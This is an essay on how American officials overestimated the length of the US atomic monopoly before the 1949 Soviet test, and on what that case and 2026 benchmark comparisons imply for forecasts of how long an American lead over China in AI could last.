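# The overestimated US nuclear monopoly as a guide to how long an American AI lead could last

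## What American officials predicted about the Soviet bomb, and why they were wrong

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test, and the Soviet Union tested its own at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. The atomic monopoly was the period of about 49 months between the two tests. American generals, scientists and intelligence analysts spent much of that time estimating when it would end, because decisions about diplomacy and demobilisation depended on it. Nearly all of them expected it to last longer than it did. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the American bomb, told the Senate in November 1945 that the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years.

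People who forecast how long the United States can stay ahead of China in artificial intelligence cite the episode as a precedent, because it too involved a leader with a powerful new technology and one serious rival. The essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, for example, draws lessons for AI from the Soviet atomic spies. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Michael Gordin offers the failed predictions as a case study for technological forecasters in general. He thinks the Americans of the 1940s had a fairly easy question, because they had only one adversary to watch and already knew the details of the technology.

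### The predictions

Gordin collected most of the individual predictions below from hearings, letters and the press. The estimates by the Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), the CIA's analytical branch, come from *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* by Steury (2005), a CIA staff historian. Truman's remark and Groves's 1948 article come from Houghton (2014) in *(W)Archives*.

| Date | Who | Prediction | Implied year |
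|---|---|---|---|
| 28 September 1945 | Groves, at the War Department | "seven to ten years" at a normal peacetime pace | 1952–1955 |
| 9 October 1945 | Groves, to the House | "from 5 to 20 years" | 1950–1965 |
| 18 October 1945 | Leo Szilard, physicist, to the House | six years | 1951 |
| 29 November 1945 | Groves, to the Senate | "probably within 15 to 20 years", more likely 20 | 1960–1965 |
| 10 December 1945 | Senator Arthur Vandenberg | "perhaps two years" | 1947 |
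| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | five years | about 1951 |
| 31 October 1946 | ORE | production "at some time between 1950 and 1953" | 1950–1953 |
| 15 December 1947 | ORE | "doubtful" before 1953, "almost certain" not before 1951 | 1953 or later |
| 14 April 1948 | J. Robert Oppenheimer, wartime head of Los Alamos | not "for a long time to come" | none given |
| 1 May 1948 | Arthur Compton, physicist | at least four years, and perhaps not before 1970 | 1952–1970 |
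| June 1948 | Groves, in a magazine | at least a decade, even with full blueprints in August 1945 | 1955 or later |
| July 1948 | CIA, to President Truman | earliest mid-1950, most probable mid-1953 | 1953 |
| Undated | Truman, as reported | "never" | never |

Groves attached conditions to each estimate. In September he allowed three years for the science and five for the industrial problems "by major effort", and his longer figure was for a programme at a peacetime pace. In October he told the House that the Soviets would need 5 to 20 years, depending on how "all-out" their effort was. The low end of that range was not far off, but by November he had dropped it and gave the Senate a range four to five times the actual wait. That range assumed that the Soviets would work in complete secrecy.

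Only Vandenberg predicted too short a time, and within months he too had changed his estimate to five years. Truman's "never" has the weakest evidence of any entry in the table. Houghton gives no date for it, while Chernyshev (2025), who works at the Russian nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov, dates it to the summer of 1949. Neither names a document.

The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (July 1948) had the most official backing. It told Truman that a first Soviet bomb was "remotely possible" by mid-1950 and that the most probable date was mid-1953. The intelligence branches of the State Department, the Army and the Air Force concurred, as did the Atomic Energy Commission. That same month, British intelligence expected a Soviet bomb by January 1951. The CIA circulated its dates again on 24 August 1949, five days before the test. Declassified records show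 that on 20 September CIA analysts produced another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date (Burr 2009). By then an Air Force weather plane had already collected radioactive debris from the explosion, and Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September.

### Soviet industry

Groves was an engineer who had built the Pentagon, and he thought the hard part of making a bomb was the industrial plant. According to Gordin, Groves accepted that Soviet physicists would master the science within a few years. But he doubted that a country wrecked by war could build the factories.

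American industrialists encouraged the doubt. Houghton found records of what they told Groves in May and June 1945. G. W. Read of DuPont, which built the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, recalled that Soviet mechanics at a Moscow ammonia plant had let machinery "pound itself to death". He said the Soviets would not live long enough to copy Hanford. DuPont's president, Walter Carpenter, estimated that the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a plant of that type if they had the basic plans. George Bucher of Westinghouse thought that with German help they could get an electromagnetic plant for separating uranium fully working in three years or more. James Rafferty of Union Carbide estimated at least ten years for a gaseous diffusion plant, which separates the bomb-grade form of uranium by passing gas through very fine barriers.

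Houghton traces Groves's confidence to these conversations, yet most of the estimates in them are well below 15 to 20 years. The estimates also differ for plutonium and enriched uranium. The Soviets used plutonium in their first bomb, and Carpenter's estimate for plutonium was close. According to Chernyshev, the Soviets issued the decree for their plutonium complex on 1 December 1945, started its reactor in June 1948 and finished the plutonium for the bomb in August 1949. Enrichment took longer, and the Soviets first tested a bomb with enriched uranium in 1951.

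Houghton calls the mistake mirror-imaging, the assumption that the Soviets would do everything the way the Americans had. Groves, for example, wrote in a 1948 magazine article that the diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had needed 12,000 construction drawings, and that the blueprints for the rest of the Oak Ridge project would cover about 500 acres. But the Soviets didn't need a diffusion plant to build their first bomb.

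A low opinion of the Soviets as people made the industrial argument easier to believe. When Truman heard of the test, he reportedly wondered how "those Asiatics" had managed it. Physicists who had met their Soviet colleagues between the wars rightly rated them much higher. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, the leading Western historian of the Soviet bomb, describes an unpublished 1941 calculation by two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of explosive material. The July 1941 British report that persuaded Churchill to go ahead gave 25 pounds, or about 11 kilograms.

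### Uranium

Groves also held a secret that made a long monopoly look safe. Through the Combined Development Trust, an Anglo-American body, he controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, most of it from the Belgian Congo. But few people had ever looked for the metal, which before the war served mainly to make a yellow pigment. Prospectors after 1945 found that it was reasonably plentiful. (*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* compares this attempt to corner a material with restrictions on AI chips.)

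At first the shortage did hold the Soviets back. According to Chernyshev's figures, they mined 2 tons of uranium ore in concentrates in 1944 and 7 tons in 1945. A search party in occupied Germany then found about 100 tons of uranium oxide, which Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the project, estimated saved a year on the first experimental reactor. In 1946 the Soviets discovered large deposits in their zone of Germany. By 1949 about 73% of their accumulated uranium had come from Germany and Czechoslovakia.

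ORE's analysts made the same mistake as Groves, despite having better evidence. According to Steury, a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported in January 1947 that the plant was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month, when the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure, in that quantity, could only be for extracting uranium metal from ore, and there was enough of it to produce as much as 60 tons of metal a month. The analysts recognised that this pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but set the evidence aside because prewar geological surveys indicated that the Soviets had too little ore to supply them. After the Soviet test, Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained of an "almost total failure" and blamed the reliance on geology.

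ORE's report of June 1947 also included a worst-case estimate that came close to the truth. It assumed that the Soviets had just started a small reactor and would proceed from there at the American pace. The Americans had taken about 31 months from their first reactor, in December 1942, to the Trinity test. The same interval from June 1947 gives January 1950, which ORE called the absolute lower limit. Kurchatov had in fact started his first reactor on 25 December 1946, and the Soviet test followed 32 months later, in August 1949. Had ORE used the right starting date, its calculation would have given that same month.

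Some of that agreement is chance, since the Soviets lost a year to a shutdown of their first plutonium production reactor. Still, it is some evidence against Steury's judgement that American experience offered no valid timeline. That experience gave the analysts a usable estimate, but they treated it as an extreme case because they believed in the ore shortage.

### Stalin's crash programme

Gordin thinks Groves and everyone else failed to account for Stalin. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee to run the project under Lavrentiy Beria, who controlled the secret police. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work on "a Russian scale" and to spare no expense, even though the country had just lost 26 or 27 million people. Official figures for 1951 show more than 600,000 people working on the project in one way or another, according to Holloway's interview with the National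 Museum of Nuclear Science & History. About 200,000 of them were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, and over 200,000 worked in construction.

Groves had considered what the Soviet economy could do under normal circumstances, but Stalin could neglect the needs of an impoverished population without facing unrest, and he could take heavy industry from Central and Eastern Europe. According to Chernyshev, hundreds of workers, half of them girls and young women, also received very high doses of radiation while making the plutonium.

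Even with all this, the Soviets built the bomb later than they had planned. Their 1945 plan called for a first test in 1947, and Beria had to tell Stalin that the project would miss that date. Vandenberg's estimate of two years, the only American guess that was too short, matched the Soviets' own target.

### Espionage

Soviet spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project, including the design of the plutonium bomb, which the Soviets copied for their first test. American forecasters did not account for this espionage. Gordin writes that Groves knew more than anyone about the Soviet penetration and seems not to have considered it at all. In July 1950, the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates still held that the Soviets had gained nothing from the spying, although Klaus Fuchs, the German-born British physicist who had been the most important of the spies,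 was already in prison.

Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviets range from none to about three years. Gordon Dean, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, in *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), estimated that Fuchs and three others together saved the Soviets at least 18 months. Burr says a year or two. Holloway, in his 1994 history *Stalin and the Bomb*, judged that the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one, which implies that espionage saved them two to three years. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* finds Holloway's estimate plausible but notes that it seems to be a subjective guess.

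Others doubt that anyone can estimate how much time spying saved the Soviets. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), Gordin leaves open whether it saved them any, because they checked the stolen data so laboriously, though he grants that it spared them much uncertainty. Wellerstein, in *Why spy?* (2015), also points out that they redid all the work independently. Carr, however, calls Fuchs's contribution decisive in *Oscar Seborer* (2020), an article written for the Los Alamos laboratory, and quotes Khariton, a veteran of the Soviet project, on the gratitude that the Soviet people owed Fuchs. Chernyshev gives Soviet scientists more credit, judging that intelligence was paramount until 1945 but that Soviet work mattered most after that.

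Part of the disagreement is about which step took the longest. Most of the work of making a bomb goes into producing the plutonium or enriched uranium, and Wellerstein says the Soviets had to figure out most of that themselves. But the stolen design did help them get around their uranium shortage. A plutonium bomb needs a complicated inward explosion to set it off, and because the Soviets had a tested design for one, they did not have to wait for enriched uranium, which was slower and more expensive to make from their poor ore.

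Spying cannot account for the whole American error. If it saved the Soviets three years, then without it they would have tested their first bomb in 1952, still before the CIA's most probable date and eight years before the earliest date Groves gave the Senate. The physicists who said 1951 would have been about right.

### Divided agencies and an undefined event

Secrecy rules meant that American intelligence agencies rarely combined what they knew, and the United States had no agents inside the Soviet Union to settle disputes. In Gordin's account, the armed services' predictions instead followed their institutional interests. The Air Force, which would deliver nuclear weapons, favoured an early date, and the Navy, perhaps afraid of becoming obsolete, favoured a late one. ORE existed to bring such views together, but it devoted none of the roughly 80 estimates it wrote between 1946 and 1949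 to the Soviet bomb, and from 1948 the Berlin crisis took up much of its attention. Steury suggests that its scientists were also unused to working with reports from covert sources, which may be why the Bitterfeld calcium made so little impression on them.

Forecasters also disagreed, often without noticing, about what "having the bomb" meant. According to Gordin, it could mean knowing the basic science, having a working reactor, conducting a first test, having a sizable stockpile, or being able to strike American cities. The choice of definition can shift the predicted date by years. Burr notes that the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and began producing them in quantity in 1953, the year the CIA had expected the first one.

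That defence does not work for the CIA, whose analysts distinguished between a first bomb and a stockpile. Its director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told the Joint Committee in October 1949 that the estimate had been off by "a few months". That is roughly true if measured from mid-1950, the earliest date in the CIA's range, but the committee's chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, then read out the most probable date, which was mid-1953.

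Loose definitions helped forecasters repeat the same estimate year after year. Gordin writes that people who said "five years" in 1945 said the same in 1947 and in 1949. The middle of ORE's range was also about five years away in October 1946, and its most probable date was again five years away in July 1948. Steury observes that the office's projections became more precise and less accurate as the analysis went on. The agreement among so many forecasters reassured their audience, although the forecasters had reached the estimate by different and sometimes contradictory reasoning.

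### Secret access and longer guesses

Gordin finds that people with more access to secret information tended to predict a longer wait for the Soviet bomb, and that less informed people made more accurate predictions. Groves, who knew the most, gave the longest range. Compton and Oppenheimer, who each knew part of the secret information, also tended toward longer estimates. Outsiders such as Vandenberg mostly settled on about five years. One possible explanation is the effort to corner the world's uranium supply, which only insiders knew about and which gave them a reason to expect delay. The estimates did not account for Soviet spying, which was also secret but was a reason to expect a bomb sooner.

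The pattern is based on a handful of people and has exceptions. Bethe had led a division at Los Alamos and still predicted five years. Compton's lower figure matched that of William Laurence, a journalist who wrote in November 1948 that the United States had about four years left.

Gordin does not credit the physicists with better judgement either. Groves had named the obstacles that slowed the Soviets most, such as the lack of uranium and the ruined state of heavy industry, but Stalin forced the industrial work through far faster than Groves had thought possible. The physicists came closer because they based their dates on the science, the one part of the work that Stalin could not speed up by terror. Soviet scientists had begun on the physics in the middle of the war.

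## What one past case can contribute to a forecast

People who apply the Soviet bomb to AI draw two different inferences from it. The first is that an American lead in AI might last about four years, because the atomic monopoly did. The second is that forecasters should shorten today's confident estimates of a long lead, because well-placed Americans in 1945 expected the monopoly to last several times longer than it did. Either inference could hold without the other. If Groves had told the Senate "four years", the monopoly's duration would be the same, but there would be no bias to correct.

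Both inferences use the case as a base rate, which is how often something happened in comparable past cases, or how long it lasted. A forecaster starts from the base rate and adjusts for what is different this time. The set of comparable cases is called the reference class, and here it has one member.

The forecasters of 1945 also had few cases to work from. Gordin points out that they knew of two attempts to build a bomb, an American one that succeeded in three and a half years and a German one that failed. Someone who ignored the German attempt and assumed the Soviets would take as long as the Americans, counting from Hiroshima, would have predicted a Soviet bomb in early 1949. That was about six months too early, but closer than any date an American official gave as the likely one. The same method fails for China, which began its programme in January 1955 and tested its first bomb in October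 1964, almost ten years later. A forecast based on one case can be very good or poor, and the forecaster can't tell which beforehand.

### Milestone lag and duration of leadership

The four years between Trinity and the first Soviet test are a milestone lag, the time between the leader reaching a capability and the follower reaching the same one. The duration of leadership, meaning how long one side stays ahead overall, was far longer in nuclear weapons. The United States kept the larger arsenal for decades after 1949, according to Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles*.

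| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 |
| 1965 | 31,139 | 6,144 |
| 1975 | 27,519 | 19,235 |
| 1985 | 23,368 | 38,582 |

The Soviet stockpile passed the American one in 1978, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Overtakes US in Nuclear Warhead Deployment*, which uses data from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. By that measure, the United States led for about 33 years, 29 of them after its monopoly ended.

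The Soviets were also further behind in building a large arsenal than they had been in building a first bomb. During the buildup, the United States led in numbers of weapons by 6 to 10 years, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997).

The American lead can also be measured by explosive power instead of the number of warheads. The National Academy of Sciences reports that the total explosive power of the American arsenal fell steadily from the mid-1960s and stayed well below the Soviet total, so by that measure the lead probably ended before 1978. In *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, Norris (2013) doubts that the lead was ever worth much. He lists American advances, including the hydrogen bomb, smaller warheads, longer-range missiles and greater accuracy, and observes that the Soviets eventually matched each one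 before the United States could exploit its superiority.

### How far to correct for bias

The overestimation ratio is the predicted waiting time divided by the actual one, both counted from the day of the prediction. The table below gives the ratio for some 1940s forecasts, taking "mid-1953" as 1 July 1953.

| Forecast | Predicted wait | Actual wait | Ratio | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard, October 1945 | 6 years | 3.9 years | 1.6 | 2.1 years too late |
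| Groves, November 1945 | 15 to 20 years | 3.75 years | 4 to 5.3 | 11 to 16 years too late |
| Vandenberg, December 1945 | 2 years | 3.7 years | 0.5 | 1.7 years too early |
| Compton's lower figure, May 1948 | 4 years | 1.3 years | 3 | 2.7 years too late |
| CIA's most probable date, July 1948 | 5 years | 1.15 years | 4.3 | 3.8 years too late |
| The same date, repeated 24 August 1949 | 3.9 years | 5 days | about 280 | 3.8 years too late |

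If an expert today predicts that some lead will last ten years, dividing by Groves's ratio of predicted to actual time gives about two years, dividing by Szilard's gives a little over six, and dividing by Vandenberg's gives almost nineteen. Groves's own ratio also changed between estimates. His September estimate of seven to ten years gives a ratio of 1.8 to 2.6, and two months later his ratio had doubled.

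The last two rows of the table show a deeper fault, which is that the ratio depends on when the forecast was made. The CIA kept the same most probable date from July 1948 to August 1949, so its error stayed at 3.8 years, yet the ratio rose from 4.3 to about 280. The same happens with any fixed date that turns out to be too late. If a forecast is made W years before an event and its predicted date is D years too late, the ratio is (W + D)/W, or 1 + D/W, which grows without limit as W approaches zero. A ratio of 4 can therefore come from a very large error made early, like Groves's, or a moderate one made late, like the CIA's, so it can't be applied to another forecast as a constant.

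Errors counted in years vary less, since most forecasters who named a date were wrong by two to four years. But that doesn't give a usable correction either, because subtracting four years from a three-year forecast would put the event in the past.

The CIA's estimates may not have been predictions at all. In a history thesis, Fay (2014) objects to historians who fault the intelligence agencies for failing to "predict" the Soviet test, arguing that intelligence estimates have a different purpose. Even if they were predictions, one outcome rarely settles whether a probability was reasonable. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of overconfidence among 2,000 national security officials, gives the example of a general who sees a 70% chance of winning a battle and then loses it. The general may have judged badly or been unlucky, and the standard way to find out is to check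 many such judgements together.

Even allowing for both points, the July 1948 estimate was wrong. The Soviets tested ten months before the earliest date the CIA had thought possible. An event outside the whole stated range is good evidence that the range was too narrow, but much weaker evidence about how far, or in which direction, other analysts will err on other questions.

### A forecast from a single duration

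The duration is easier to work with, because there is a standard way to calculate what one observed waiting time implies about the next. The calculation below is an illustration, not a published estimate.

If leads end at random, with the same chance of ending in each month, their durations follow an exponential distribution with rate λ, the chance per month that a lead ends. Nobody knows λ, so the starting assumption, before seeing any case, is that it could be of any size, with equal weight on each factor of ten. This is called a scale-invariant prior. Its density is proportional to 1/λ, and it gives the same result whether durations are counted in months or years.

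Now observe one lead of length T. The probability density of that observation is λe^(−λT). Multiplying by the prior cancels the λ in front, and after scaling, the updated density for the rate is Te^(−λT). For any given λ, the chance that the next lead lasts longer than t is e^(−λt). Averaging over the possible rates gives

P(next lead lasts longer than t) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) · Te^(−λT) dλ = T/(T + t).

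The atomic monopoly lasted about 49.5 months. The formula gives the next lead an even chance of lasting longer than that, so the median forecast is also 49.5 months. The next lead has a 90% chance of lasting longer than one-ninth of that time and a 10% chance of lasting longer than nine times it, so the 80% interval runs from 5.5 months to about 37 years. The chance that it lasts less than a year is 20%, and the chance that it lasts more than ten years is 29%.

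"About four years" is a defensible middle value, but the top of the interval is 81 times the bottom. Even this range assumes that an American AI lead belongs in the same class as the nuclear monopoly. It also assumes that the chance of the lead ending is the same every month, which is doubtful at the short end, since no country could have built a plutonium plant in the first few months after Trinity.

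The choice of what to measure matters even more. If the forecast uses the 33 years for which the United States had more warheads than the Soviet Union, instead of the 49.5 months of its monopoly, the median becomes 33 years and the interval runs from under 4 years to almost 300. Both periods come from the same rivalry, and a forecaster who wants to know how long one country will stay ahead overall has at least as much reason to use the longer one.

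### Other technology races

More cases would narrow the range, and the hydrogen bomb is the closest one available. The United States first tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb on 1 November 1952, and the Soviets first tested one on 22 November 1955, about 37 months later. Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* quotes CIA historians who counted the Soviet test of August 1953 as the equivalent, "a scant nine months" after the American one, but that device got most of its energy from fission.

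With two observed durations that add up to S, the formula above becomes (S/(S + t))². If the second duration is nine months, the median forecast falls from 49.5 months to 24, and the 80% interval runs from about 3 months to 10.5 years. If it is 37 months, the median is 36 months and the interval runs from about 5 months to 15.5 years. Adding a second case cuts the upper end of the interval by more than half, but the median changes by a year depending on which Soviet test is counted. The narrower interval is somewhat misleading, because the formula treats the two cases as independent even though they involve the same two countries and many of the same scientists.

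*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) widens the class of cases further. In a chapter on whether one AI project could get far enough ahead to dominate the world, the philosopher Nick Bostrom includes a table of strategically important technology races, with the years in which different countries reached each technology. For every row, as for the hydrogen bomb, someone has to decide what counts as the same achievement.

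Bostrom also gives reasons why gaps differ between races. Followers who can easily copy the leader's ideas will stay close. But copying doesn't necessarily help more as the gap widens, and Bostrom compares a follower who has dropped too far back to a cyclist who no longer gets shelter from the riders in front. Elsewhere in the book, he notes that most projects hold only a small share of the world's talent, but treats the Manhattan Project as an exception because so many of the best physicists had gone to Los Alamos that it had more relevant ability than the rest of the world combined. If that concentration helped produce the four-year monopoly, a project with a more typical share of talent might have a shorter one.

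Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, has asked how common it is for one group to be three years or more ahead of its nearest competitor. The atomic bomb counts as such a lead, but the hydrogen bomb counts only if the Soviet test of 1955 is taken as the one that matched the American bomb. Kokotajlo's interest came from his argument in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a lead could be decisive even if AI improved gradually. He later added a note saying that the argument contained a big mistake. The question of how common long leads are doesn't depend on that argument, but answering it would require a list of races that weren't chosen for their long leads.

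### Errors in the other direction

Americans have also expected too much of their rivals. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes two such cases. Many of the scientists who pressed for the Manhattan Project feared that Germany would get the bomb first. But Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942, after his advisers estimated that a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war. In the late 1950s, leading American experts believed that the Soviets were ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles, a supposed lead known as the missile gap. The official estimate in 1961 was four Soviet missiles, against about forty American ones.

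Szilard gave one of the better estimates of when the Soviets would have a bomb, but he had also feared a German one. Someone who generally expects rivals to move fast will look prescient about the Soviets and alarmist about the Germans. Groves judged the German effort better than the Soviet one. Jackson, in *Book Review Roundtable*, summarises Houghton's argument that American intelligence on the German bomb succeeded because Groves controlled all of it, while the later effort against the Soviets was scattered among agencies. If Houghton is right, the overestimate of the US monopoly owed a good deal to how intelligence work was organised, and analysts organised differently may not repeat it.

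Analysts can also skew their estimates towards the error they think would do less harm. According to the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, Cold War analysts of Soviet forces leaned towards the most plausible worst case because they thought that underestimating a threat could bring disaster, while overestimating it would only lead to more preparation than necessary. Adjusting those estimates for the mistake of 1949, by assuming that the Soviets were even further along, would have made them worse.

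The estimates were sometimes right. Gordin notes that the Americans announced China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, a few weeks before it happened. Predicting a test a few weeks ahead is much easier than predicting one years ahead, so this success doesn't offset the failure of 1949. But researchers have also scored many longer-range judgements about nuclear proliferation.

The online appendix to *Learning to Predict Proliferation* covers 199 testable American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether particular countries would pursue nuclear weapons, usually within ten years. The analysts were right in 21 of 43 cases in 1957 and 1958, and in 135 of 156 from 1960 onwards. Their bias also reversed within those few years, even though the government and the subject stayed the same. In the 1950s they made 18 false predictions that a country would seek the bomb and missed 4 countries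 that did. In the 1960s they made 8 false predictions and missed 13.

Alex Bollfrass, a researcher at Harvard, reached a broadly similar result from American, British and German archives. Writing for Good Authority, Bollfrass reports that American and British estimates of nuclear programmes were correct well over 90% of the time. From the 1960s onwards, when analysts erred, they underestimated a country's progress ten times as often as they overestimated it. They also did worse on larger and more complex programmes. These findings give some support to people who expect the 1949 mistake to recur with a large rival. They support the direction of the mistake but not a factor of four or five, because scoring estimates as right or wrong doesn't measure how many years too long an analyst expected to wait.

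Bollfrass adds that scholars, journalists and politicians tend to judge intelligence by its famous failures, such as Pearl Harbor, because inquiries and news investigations expose mistakes and pass over routine competence. A reference class made up of only the 21 assessments from the 1960s that failed would suggest that the analysts were always wrong, when they were right 87% of the time. Groves's testimony is well known because his range was the longest and it failed badly. Szilard's forecast of six years is less striking, and a ratio taken from the most quotable forecast will be larger than one taken from a typical forecast.

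People are also more likely to remember races for certain technologies. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay in the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, suggests that people remember the nuclear race because a country either has the bomb or does not. For the same reason, the start and end of the atomic monopoly can be dated to the day. A technology that spreads and improves gradually has no such dates, so it is seldom listed as a race, however long one country led in it.

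## How the case is used in forecasts of the American AI lead

Analysts estimate the American lead in AI by comparing how American and Chinese models perform on tests. Most of their 2026 estimates put the best Chinese models one to nine months behind. The size of the lead became a more pressing question in July, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American AI leaders and policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates of six to twelve months.

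### How far behind Chinese models are

The research group Epoch AI has the longest record. It combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, by jointly estimating each test's difficulty and each model's ability. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, runs its own tests in fields such as cybersecurity, software and mathematics. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compares open-weight models with closed ones, and The Decoder reported its result. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) placed Kimi K3 on two indices soon after the model's release.

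Two later figures come from the press. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, gave one in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state newspaper China Daily. The most recent is from Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, who says the gap may widen, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

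| Source | Comparison | Date | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, Epoch index | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, in The Decoder | Best open-weight and closed models | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
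| scaling01 | Kimi K3, Epoch index | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Zhang, in China Daily | Chinese and American models in general | October 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| Ahmed | Chinese models and their competitors | November 2026 | Up to 9 months |

These are all milestone lags, and a country can lead for a long time even if its rival is only a short way behind. On Epoch's index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, so by the end of 2025 the United States had led for about three years, with China only seven months behind on average.

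Much of the spread in estimates of the lag comes from the choice of tests. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to short coding problems and agentic tasks, which a model carries out in many steps. Kimi K3 is strong at both. On the broader Epoch index, scaling01 finds a lag more than three times as long for the same model. If the trends in each index continue, Chinese models will overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on the Epoch index.

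The gap is even wider in some fields. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In tests on 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, running code of its own choosing on the target, while the best American models did so in an average of 20 cases.

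Analysts also disagree about how to measure the lead. Most look backward and ask how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. CAISI's eight-month figure is measured this way. According to Digital Today, DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. A forward-looking measure is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, which is closer to what people wanted to know about the Soviet bomb. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, and scaling01 estimates that a Chinese model will match it between 6.6 and 12.5 months after that date. This is longer than the backward-looking gap because the best American scores have been rising faster than the Chinese ones.

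The measured lag also depends on the date, because it is shortest on the day a strong Chinese model comes out. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis in July and ninth by September, according to *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. American companies had released new models in the meantime. Comparing release dates may also understate the American lead, since scaling01 suspects American labs were holding back their strongest models in July.

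Some widely reported figures measure the gap in performance, not time. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and at about 3% after DeepSeek released a new model in September. A small difference in scores can still take many months to close. For example, Stanford's AI Index put the American advantage at 2.7% in March 2026, and the next month CAISI found a lag of eight months.

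### Who cites the atomic monopoly

According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, experts and officials regularly compare the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every field, to that of nuclear weapons. One parallel they draw is with the short American nuclear monopoly. Most of them treat its length as a warning, but they disagree about what the danger is.

In *A Cold War Model for AI* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt use the US nuclear monopoly to argue for deterrence. They write that the monopoly lasted only four years before Soviet scientists "achieved parity", and that the resulting balance of terror led to mutual assured destruction. They treat the end of the monopoly as the end of the American lead, but the lead in warheads lasted decades longer.

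AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) also opens with the four-year monopoly, but emphasises the arms race that followed, which brought the United States closer to destruction than ever before. President Kennedy put the chance of disaster in the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and one in two. The essay concludes that the United States and China have a shared interest in not racing. This argument would be about as strong if the monopoly had lasted ten years.

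Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, comes closest to saying how long an AI lead would last. In his *2025 letter* (Wang, 2025), he doubts that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a permanent advantage. Chinese labs are behind, he writes, "but not by years", and would probably follow closely. Unless the advantage were decisive immediately, he argues, the United States might not keep a monopoly on the technology, just as it could not keep one on the bomb. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes the passage at length.

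Wang relies mainly on the current state of Chinese AI as evidence and uses the bomb as an illustration. Sam Roggeveen adds in the Lowy essay that the lesson depends on the kind of conflict. Being first mattered a great deal in the Second World War, but it is less clear that coming second, third or fourth made much difference in the Cold War.

The philosopher Toby Ord is more cautious. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), he calls the history "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land", and warns that events might turn out differently even under the same conditions. He also looks beyond the Soviet case, because all five major powers in the war attempted a bomb and their programmes can show which obstacles were hardest. Like Gordin, he thinks uranium was too plentiful for the Americans and British to keep control of it for long.

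Only Gordin focuses on the failed predictions themselves, which he calls "not an encouraging precedent". He compares them with forecasts of when someone will build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most things people can, and makes no claim about the gap between the United States and China. He sees two of the old problems in today's forecasts. Companies now keep their work secret, as governments did then, so each forecaster again sees only part of the evidence. Forecasters also have not settled what they are predicting, partly because nobody yet knows what such a system would be like.

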